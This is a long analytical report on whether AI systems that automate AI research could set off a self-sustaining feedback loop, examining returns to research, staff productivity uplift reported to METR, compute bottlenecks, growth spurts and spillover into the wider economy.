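Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from historical growth rates. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The return is then the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of about 1.

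Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of algorithms on capability from the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that better algorithms work just like more compute. Models score about 4.5 points higher on the index for each doubling of training compute, and the relationship has stayed close to a straight line over a huge range of compute. Cunningham and colleagues count one index point as one logarithmic unit of capability, which gives a slope of about 6.5.

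To gain one more point on the index, a company needs algorithms about 1/6.5, or 15%, more efficient. With a return of 1, finding them takes about 15% more research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if each new point makes research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research that much more productive.

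Nobody has directly measured how much each point adds to productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear uplift from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading that uplift evenly over the 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. Each point therefore supplies a little over half the effort needed for the next.

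This feedback is strong, but not strong enough to sustain itself. If AI supplies 56% of the growth in research effort, and people and new chips supply the other 44%, algorithms end up improving about 2.3 times as fast as they would with people and chips alone. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before therefore doesn't imply that the feedback can sustain itself. If algorithms supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, and feedback two-thirds as strong as the self-sustaining level would eventually achieve that. Weaker feedback could do so for a while if models suddenly became much more useful. Feedback that had just become self-sustaining could also produce the same figure in its first months.

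The 9% is also an average, and the condition depends on the gain from the latest point. If models gave researchers no help over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight, each of those later points would add about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the condition does not hold yet but might soon.

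The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year and changes only that figure:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Extra research effort each index point must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
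| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a true fourfold uplift across all research would already be enough for the feedback to sustain itself. The tenfold estimate covers every stage of making a model, while the threefold one covers only pre-training, so the higher figure can't simply be dismissed.

Growth in research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they didn't know how much of research spending it represents. Including it would lower the return, since the same progress would have taken more effort. Ball reports a similar objection to METR's findings in Hyperdimensional, that Anthropic's capabilities seem to be growing because its spending on compute is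 growing even faster.

### Why a twelvefold uplift would not settle it

In the autumn, Anthropic staff told METR that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, a twelvefold gain gives ln 12 / 16, or about 15.5% per point, just above the threshold.

The figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold answer is very likely too high. The internal model is also newer than Opus 4.8 and presumably scores higher. If it scores eight points higher, the twelvefold gain is spread over 24 points, or about 10% per point.

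Labour is also only part of research effort. Greenblatt's formula, which accounts for the compute that experiments need, converts the twelvefold gain in labour into a 3.9-fold gain in research effort. This averages 8.5% a point over 16 points, a little over half the threshold. The same correction lowers the rate for the fourfold figure from 9% a point to about 5%.

The change in the staff's answers deserves more attention than their level. The twelvefold figure was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, that doubling would be an increase of more than 15% per point at face value. To exceed 15% after the correction for labour, the gap would have to be less than about 2.5 points. Outsiders can't do this calculation, because METR's report uses Anthropic's own index.

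### How quickly ideas have run out before

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson consider a later stage, when AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so the effect of algorithms on capability times the effect of capability on research effort equals one, compared with 0.56 in the calibration above. Whether the feedback sustains itself therefore depends only on the return to research.

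Because the return describes how fast ideas run out, researchers can estimate it from periods when people did the work. Epoch AI, for example, compared the efficiency of image-recognition programs between 2012 and 2022, which doubled about every nine months, with the number of researchers in the field. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, adds estimates for language models. The table gives figures for several fields, mostly as later papers compiled them:

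| Field | Central estimate of the return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | not given |

Most of these estimates are above one, but researchers are hard to count, and headcount is a poor measure of their ability. Eth and Davidson also tried a cruder check on algorithms of every kind. Typical efficiency on large problems rose 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. That suggests a return of about 4, which they advise treating with particular caution.

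They then raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because these figures miss most new capabilities and much of what developers add after training. Assuming a fixed supply of chips lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in these fields had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and make easy discoveries at each new scale. With a fixed supply of chips, those easy discoveries might never come.

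A high return is not enough by itself to sustain the feedback. Davidson estimates a return of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the chips used in AI. Neither industry had runaway growth, because people were doing the research and better chips did not add more chip designers.

Recent evidence on AI spending points in the opposite direction from most of the estimates in the table. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which every estimate here allows for to some degree.

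### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

All of these estimates treat research as one quantity, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

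Tadepalli's model separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough for the feedback to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, and progress then depends on how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips are spread across all of them, so each task gets less computing power.

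For efficiency, he divides the growth in the work AI gets out of a chip, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. On the logarithmic scale economists use for growth, the ratio is 1.07, which is barely enough for the feedback to sustain itself.

For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He counts only the 46% of that growth that he attributes to better software, because more compute would not be available in a software-only explosion. He then uses the time that skilled people took on the 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On those figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

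Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56% of them, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. His firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

The capability estimate looks too high. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, as if only length made a task hard. Choosing which experiment to run may take a researcher ten minutes, yet AI is still worse at it than at many jobs that take a day. METR also built its tasks to test AI systems, and they may not match the mix of work in a laboratory. If the tasks left to people are short but hard to automate, longer time horizons won't remove them, and capability could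 become the weak point.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely. But it treats AI with better judgement than any person as just more efficient at the same task, which may understate the value of that judgement and so make an explosion look less likely.

### Why the answers differ so much

Naam estimates a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues do. He claims the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. With Cunningham and colleagues' other figures, each index point would then add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the total uplift over 16 points would be 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold. The top of that range matches the 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher at OpenAI that Naam cites elsewhere.

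The gap between them depends largely on whether one uses what staff say about their productivity or what a company can count. After the correction for labour, the fourfold survey answer gives a loop strength of about 0.3, which would have to roughly triple for the loop to sustain itself. The 0.3 estimate is much closer to Naam's figure, and a better guess than 0.56 for the period the survey covers. METR's later evidence suggests the loop has strengthened since.

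The other estimates differ mainly because they describe different moments:

| Estimate | What it describes | Strength of the loop (threshold is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | The loop in September 2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Average effect of models since early 2025 | about 0.56, or 0.3 after correcting for labour |
| Eth and Davidson | After AI does all the research, with fixed chips | 0.5 to 2 |
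| Tadepalli | Where recent trends would eventually lead, with fixed chips and staff | about 1, range 0.4 to 2.2 |

All four rows could be true at once. The loop would be too weak to sustain itself today, stronger as AI takes over more of the work, and close to the threshold once AI does nearly all of it. The disagreement about an explosion is then about the last stage, where the evidence comes from old data on chess, vision and language models.

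The calibration also omits economic feedback, in which better AI brings in revenue that buys chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this feedback adds to that of the research loop, so a research loop of 0.56 would need only 0.44 from economic feedback to reach the self-sustaining threshold of 1. They left economic feedback out because it is slower and would require five more elasticities that nobody has measured well.

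Burtsev adds another reason why estimates for a single company could be too low. Companies hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and sometimes use the same models. Suppose that each 1% gain at either of two companies brings a further 0.7% at that company and 0.4% at the other. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together each 1% gain brings a further 1.1%. He doesn't estimate how strong these connections are. Anthropic's secrecy about its methods suggests that the companies believe copying matters.

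If the feedback only slightly exceeded the threshold, growth would be slow at first, because each round of improvement takes time. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.2 and rounds of three months, the extra progress from the loop takes at least eleven months to double, however much research effort the company has. With a reproduction number of 2, it takes at least three months. A reproduction number of 1.1 would therefore be hard to tell from 0.9 within a year, though the difference would matter a great deal over several years.

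### Growth spurts

The feedback can be strong enough to sustain itself for a while and then become too weak. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they expect such spurts because AI helps with some parts of AI development much more than others.

Suppose that half the compute in a training run goes to arithmetic and half to moving data between chips. AI agents make the arithmetic ten times as efficient but can't improve the data movement. The run now needs 55% of the original compute, so overall efficiency has risen 1.8-fold. At the start, each 1% improvement in the arithmetic saved about 0.5% of the total compute. Now it saves only 0.09%, because arithmetic is a much smaller share of the total. The feedback through the arithmetic is less than a fifth as strong as it was, even though the agents are just as good at improving the arithmetic.

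A spurt can also end when one component reaches its limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its potential, research can at most double their efficiency. Other parts of AI development have improved by factors of hundreds and may have far more room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results take little compute to check, such as running finished models faster or getting more out of an existing model. New network designs are harder because a convincing test may require a large training run. If AI helps mainly with work that takes little compute to test, the feedback loop could look self-sustaining for months, then slow when further progress depends on large training runs.

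As Tadepalli summarises it, the apple-picking model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty treats improvements as apples on a tree, with the harder ones hanging higher. AI can pick any apple below a certain height, and because the model assumes AI labour is abundant, it picks those quickly. More copies of the same AI can't reach the rest. A better AI can reach a new layer, so progress might come in bursts after each release.

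Whether bursts of progress sustain themselves depends on how much the improvements an AI finds help the next AI find more. If the next AI can find only half as many new improvements, each burst will be smaller than the last, and progress will fade. If it can find more than its predecessor did, the bursts will grow, provided that many harder improvements remain to be found. Cunningham and colleagues say researchers have widely observed quick diminishing returns when AI works on algorithms by itself, which is evidence that the easy improvements do run out. But those observations mostly describe a fixed model working on a fixed problem, while a company keeps replacing the model.

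This makes the first year of acceleration a poor guide to the next. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that some people interpret METR's doubling as a one-time jump. AI agents may have worked through a backlog of improvements that people had known about but never had time to make. If so, progress at Anthropic should slow when the backlog is gone, even as its agents get better. If the acceleration comes mostly from improvements that older models could not have found, it should last longer.

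Burtsev reaches the same conclusion by assuming that research gets harder without limit as an approach nears its ceiling. Any feedback of limited strength then becomes too weak to sustain itself before the approach reaches that ceiling. A new approach can raise the ceiling and start the process again, and AI's weakness at choosing problems would matter most in finding one.

### The data that would settle it

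Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could measure and publish. The biggest gaps are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and how many technical advances come from AI. They found no public figures for the agents' share of spending. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency stop around 2024 because companies no longer reveal how much compute they use for training.

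In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all his other inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the fastest fifth had one. The estimates of efficiency growth he combined range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any size of training run, which may be the only kind available if the supply of chips stops growing.

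The best evidence on how capability affects research effort would come from a randomised trial inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues want a trial that measures the productivity gained from a better model, rather than from using AI at all. A company could give a new model to half of its research teams a month before the others and compare their output. If the new model were five index points better, it would have to slightly more than double research output for the loop to sustain itself. A trial should be able to detect a difference that large, but the 15% gain required from a one-point upgrade would probably be too small to distinguish from noise.

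A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. The answers would indicate how far extra labour can make up for scarce chips. They would be opinions, but managers make decisions about staffing and compute every week, so their answers would be more useful than staff estimates of how much slower they would be without Claude.

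Outsiders can also follow public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where participants compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR has classified the contest's improvements by whether they came from people or agents. However, the training runs are tiny, and the easiest improvements may already have been found.

METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on agents during its weeks inside the company, so some of the missing data already exist. Checking most of the condition requires only growth rates and shares of spending, which would reveal little to competitors. A company could report a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency and a tripling of research effort over a year without revealing how its algorithms work.

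## Whether computing power limits AI research

Estimates of how much AI progress speeds up further progress differ partly because nobody knows how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers usually have to train models to test an idea, so if a company gained a million AI researchers but no new chips, most of them might have to wait for computing time.

### Where research compute goes

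Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running finished models. The final training runs of the models it released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research total. The largest of them, for GPT-4.5, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

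The other 90%, often described as spending on experiments, also paid for generating training data and for training models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how to spread one of the larger sums over several years.

Still, the pattern isn't unique to OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending to sell stock. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

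OpenAI could have repeated its final training runs only about nine times with the $4.5 billion it spent on everything else, so it could not have tried thousands of ideas at full size. How much a chip shortage slows research therefore depends on how well small tests predict full-size results.

### A formula for researchers and chips

Economists usually describe the combination of two inputs with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. With K for research compute, L for research labour and Y for the pace of progress:

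Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ). This elasticity is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher if researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

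Extra labour can raise the pace only up to a ceiling if the elasticity is below one. At exactly one, ρ is zero and the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling, although doubling labour less than doubles the pace. Greenblatt's rule of thumb has this form, with exponents of 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour.

Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Suppose AI research has the same ρ, with equal weights on researchers and chips. If K and L start at 1, Y is also 1. Multiplying the researchers by ten while keeping the chips fixed reduces L^ρ to 0.40, so the bracket becomes 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70. Raising 0.70 to the power −2.5 gives 2.4, so progress is 2.4 times as fast. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the bracket approaches 0.5, which limits the speedup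 to 5.7 times, no matter how many researchers there are or how fast they think.

The table shows how much the result depends on ρ, with the chips fixed and equal weights throughout:

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
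| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling limits the speed of progress, and a company that reaches it could still advance. But ideas get harder to find, and a company at the ceiling can't add effort to compensate, so it would gradually slow down. However high the ceiling is, the feedback can't sustain itself forever on a fixed stock of chips.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

The manufacturing figure is a stand-in for one measured in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on wages, headcounts, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data ran from 2014 to 2024 with gaps, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

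Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Over that decade, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This elasticity means that chips and researchers can easily replace each other, so a fixed supply of chips need not stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its latest models, because a realistic experiment needs more compute as models get larger. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Yet the companies did not shift their spending toward researchers, as they would have if researchers could substitute for experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative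 value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Each version has a serious weakness. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it changed it enormously. The version with frontier-size experiments depends on an assumption about the quantity it is supposed to measure. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, which makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on its final training runs. An error of that size would cancel out if it were constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a ratio that changed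 over the decade could leave their second estimate badly wrong.

The contrast held in every check the study reports, but the numbers were less stable. With compute prices calculated another way, the raw-compute elasticity fell from 2.6 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. The study is most useful for showing that the answer depends on whether researchers need large experiments, though it doesn't show whether they do.

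Ho and Whitfill, who compiled some of the estimates of how quickly ideas run out, think that more statistical analysis of the same sparse data won't resolve this. They also showed that a fixed supply of chips could keep the feedback from sustaining itself even if it put no ceiling on progress. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly one, and compute takes about two thirds of research spending, labour accounts for only a third of the effect. Their central estimates of the return to research ran from 1.3 to 1.9, and dividing them by three puts them all below the level at which the feedback could sustain itself.

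Ho and Whitfill propose experiments in which a company or funder gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compares what they discover. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill concede that a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run one.

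### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran scaling tests of this kind at a size a university can afford. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took well-known improvements from that period and measured how much compute a small model needed with and without each one. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Even with other researchers' estimates for the improvements they could not test, the total was under 100.

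Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The main one is the Transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In small runs, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a factor of about 350.

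The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a recipe for dividing a compute budget between a larger network and more training text. The recipe gave too little to the text, partly because they had worked it out on small models. At the sizes they tested, it performed about as well as the recipe that replaced it in 2022, which did better only in larger runs. By 2023 the correction had produced a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the corrected recipe together make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

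This supports the view that a shortage of chips limits the discovery of new ideas as well as their use. An idea that looks worse than the standard method in a small test might overtake it at full scale, so a company with few chips may not notice that the idea is excellent. Kaplan's recipe shows that small experiments can mislead even very capable researchers.

But the finding is easy to overstate. If a company's compute stopped growing, the company would still have an enormous amount, and a new method like the Transformer would deliver its full benefit at that scale. The company would, however, lose the extra benefit that older methods bring each time training runs get larger. Historical rates of algorithmic progress include that benefit, so a forecaster who applies them to a fixed supply of chips will overestimate future progress.

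The Transformer also had a clear lead in the small tests, and Gundlach and colleagues could see it widening across models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. So researchers can sometimes spot a gain that grows with scale by testing at several small sizes and following the trend. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won, which helped. Their factor of 350 also depends on extrapolating that trend very far, and they did not test training data, reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

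### Whether researchers can stretch a fixed supply

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, is the most thorough reply to the compute objection, which he calls one of the strongest against an explosion. He thinks the estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research, and that most of the differences between the two fields make compute less of a limit there.

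Davidson points out that the studies behind the manufacturing value typically cover situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the 5.7, but equally a reason to distrust a more generous figure. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the typical one. Their median answer was six times.

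The rest of his case concerns the experiments. Researchers with plenty of time can design each test more carefully, stop failing runs early and cut waste from every program involved. As algorithms become more efficient, training a model of a given ability also takes less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments on it. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* illustrates the gains available outside training. After improvements throughout its software, the company offers a model as good as its predecessor at half the price. If serving customers takes less compute, more is left for research.

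A sceptic can answer that the number of experiments near full size stays the same, because full-size training runs grow as fast as efficiency does. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has already fallen sharply over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

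His best argument makes an elasticity near zero hard to believe. It is weaker as evidence about a fixed supply of compute, because total research compute grew enormously over the same decade. Researchers could run fewer full-size experiments but far more at every smaller size. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that larger training runs produced part of the progress he cites. However, companies can choose how large a full-size run is. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. A smaller final run leaves room for more experiments close to its size.

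Davidson's last argument is that the manufacturing value of ρ has absurd consequences. Most economic estimates of ρ lie between −1.2 and −0.15, which puts the highest possible speed at between 2 and 100 times today's. Given what trillions of superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips, he finds a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible and doubts any below 30. He bases this view on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

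METR's figures for Anthropic don't show whether ρ is 0 or −0.4. With equal weights on researchers and computing power, AI that makes progress 1.7 times as fast must make researchers 2.9 times as productive if ρ is 0, and 3.3 times if ρ is −0.4. Nobody can measure researchers' productivity precisely enough to distinguish these two gains. If ρ were −1, researchers would have to be 5.7 times as productive, which is more than most careful estimates but less than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

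Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but might well stop it later. The table partly supports him. With ten times the researchers, the four values of ρ give paces between 1.8 and 3.2, and even the manufacturing value allows progress several times as fast as today's. But with a thousand times the researchers, the paces at the two ends of his preferred range differ threefold. His replies make a much stronger case for a burst of fast progress than for a long run of accelerating progress on fixed chips. He seems to agree, since he gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year. He also thinks his report with Eth, which assumed a ρ of zero, was probably a little too optimistic about how well labour replaces chips.

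### Chips in 2026

Until recently, the AI agents that help with research used a negligible amount of compute. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that their share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in the six months to July. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been below 1% in January. Even a starting share of 0.2% would have reached 20% by July. OpenAI warned that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

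Use of AI agents has kept rising. In mid-August, according to OpenAI, its agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a member of its research staff. A later OpenAI report shows that by October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth were each using at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but compute now supplies both inputs in the formula.

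OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, so they regarded the two losses as about equally bad. If the elasticity is one, these answers imply a weight of about 0.59 for compute, between Greenblatt's 0.45 and the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill used. They also imply that the agents made research only about 1.2 times as fast. The weight would be less reliable over longer periods, since a team can get by without some of its colleagues more easily for three months than for three years.

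The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that 101 people took part in the survey. It also reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's own index, they have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio is again about 1.2, though the two indexes may not be strictly comparable. So far, a huge rise in the use of agents has come with a small rise in the pace of progress, as one would expect if something else, quite possibly compute, were holding research back.

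A recent incident at OpenAI shows how quickly researchers can find uses for spare chips. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. Over the following week, the compute going to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but researchers increased their work on other models enough to make up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had experiments waiting. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The incident can't show how much more chips would speed up research, because the waiting experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

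METR's view is that Anthropic faces no major bottleneck over the next twelve months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said it was not confident in that conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing about fourfold a year, so the company could see no compute bottleneck during that growth and still run into one as soon as it slowed.

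The supply of compute is still growing for now. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Extra chips on this scale ease the shortage directly, and a supply that triples every year is far from the fixed one that Davidson and his critics debate.

Growth at this pace requires the leading companies to take a larger share of the world's chips each year. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You (2026) expects that after a few more years such growth would require an economic transformation. If the leading companies' compute triples every year while the world's doubles, their share rises by half each year. Starting from a fifth of the world's compute, they would have all of it after four years. From then on, their compute could grow no faster than chip factories and power stations allow.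 If researchers and chips are hard to substitute for each other, AI research would slow toward the same pace.

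## Whether faster AI progress spreads to the wider economy

The leading AI companies can keep multiplying their chips only while someone pays for them, and beyond a certain scale the money has to come from the whole economy. How far AI's gains spread therefore determines whether the wider economy accelerates, and may also determine how long AI research can keep speeding up.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

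Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's capabilities into narrow and broad ones. Narrow capabilities help improve algorithms, for example by making training code faster or finding better settings for a model. Broad capabilities, such as judging whether a supplier is reliable or noticing that a customer has asked for the wrong product, raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow kind, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI got better at most other work at an ordinary pace.

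Whether faster AI progress spreads to the wider economy depends on how much each gain in algorithms adds to AI's broad capabilities. Suppose that once algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient as when the explosion began, they are improving twice as fast, but each gain adds only a quarter as much to broad capabilities. AI would then be getting better at useful work only half as fast as it was at the start.

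Cunningham and colleagues guess that the effect of algorithms on capability stays roughly constant, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a nearly straight line with each doubling of compute. But the index consists mostly of tasks that a computer can grade, so it is better evidence about mathematics and programming than about managing a building site. They still think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly.

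They also call the division a strong simplification, and gains could spread across it. An AI that searches for higher benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning after its release, and either would help in an office as much as in a laboratory. Ordinary use also produces training data. When an AI handles insurance claims, for example, a developer can train the next model on the decisions that people corrected. Such data builds up slowly in work where nobody knows for months or years whether a decision was right.

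### A singularity within six years

Most models of an intelligence explosion cover only AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35155) adds the rest of the economy and describes two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector helps another, as when better software helps design better chips, which run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

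The general test involves a matrix, a table of how strongly each sector's progress affects every other's. With two sectors the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a 1% gain in software leads to a further a% in software and c% elsewhere, while a 1% gain elsewhere leads to a further d% elsewhere and b% in software. If a and d are both below one, neither sector can sustain its own acceleration. Together they can if:

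b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

If a is 0.8 and d is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.18, and links of 0.45 in each direction are enough. If a is only 0.5, the right-hand side rises to 0.45, and each link must be about 0.67. If either link is zero, the other has no effect, however strong it is. This happens in a purely narrow acceleration, where the economy gains nothing from better AI and so has nothing extra to put back into it.

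In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Automating 5% of other work can add only a little feedback, so the acceleration probably comes mostly from software. Eth and Davidson could place the strength of the software feedback loop only between 0.5 and 2. Near the top of that range, software progress would explode without help from other sectors, while near the bottom a singularity would require strong links to the rest of the economy.

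Software research must also be fully automated before the six years begin. Anthropic reports that AI completes none of the company's research tasks fully autonomously. Lifland and colleagues think that could change in about a year, while critics who doubt AI's research judgement think it could take much longer.

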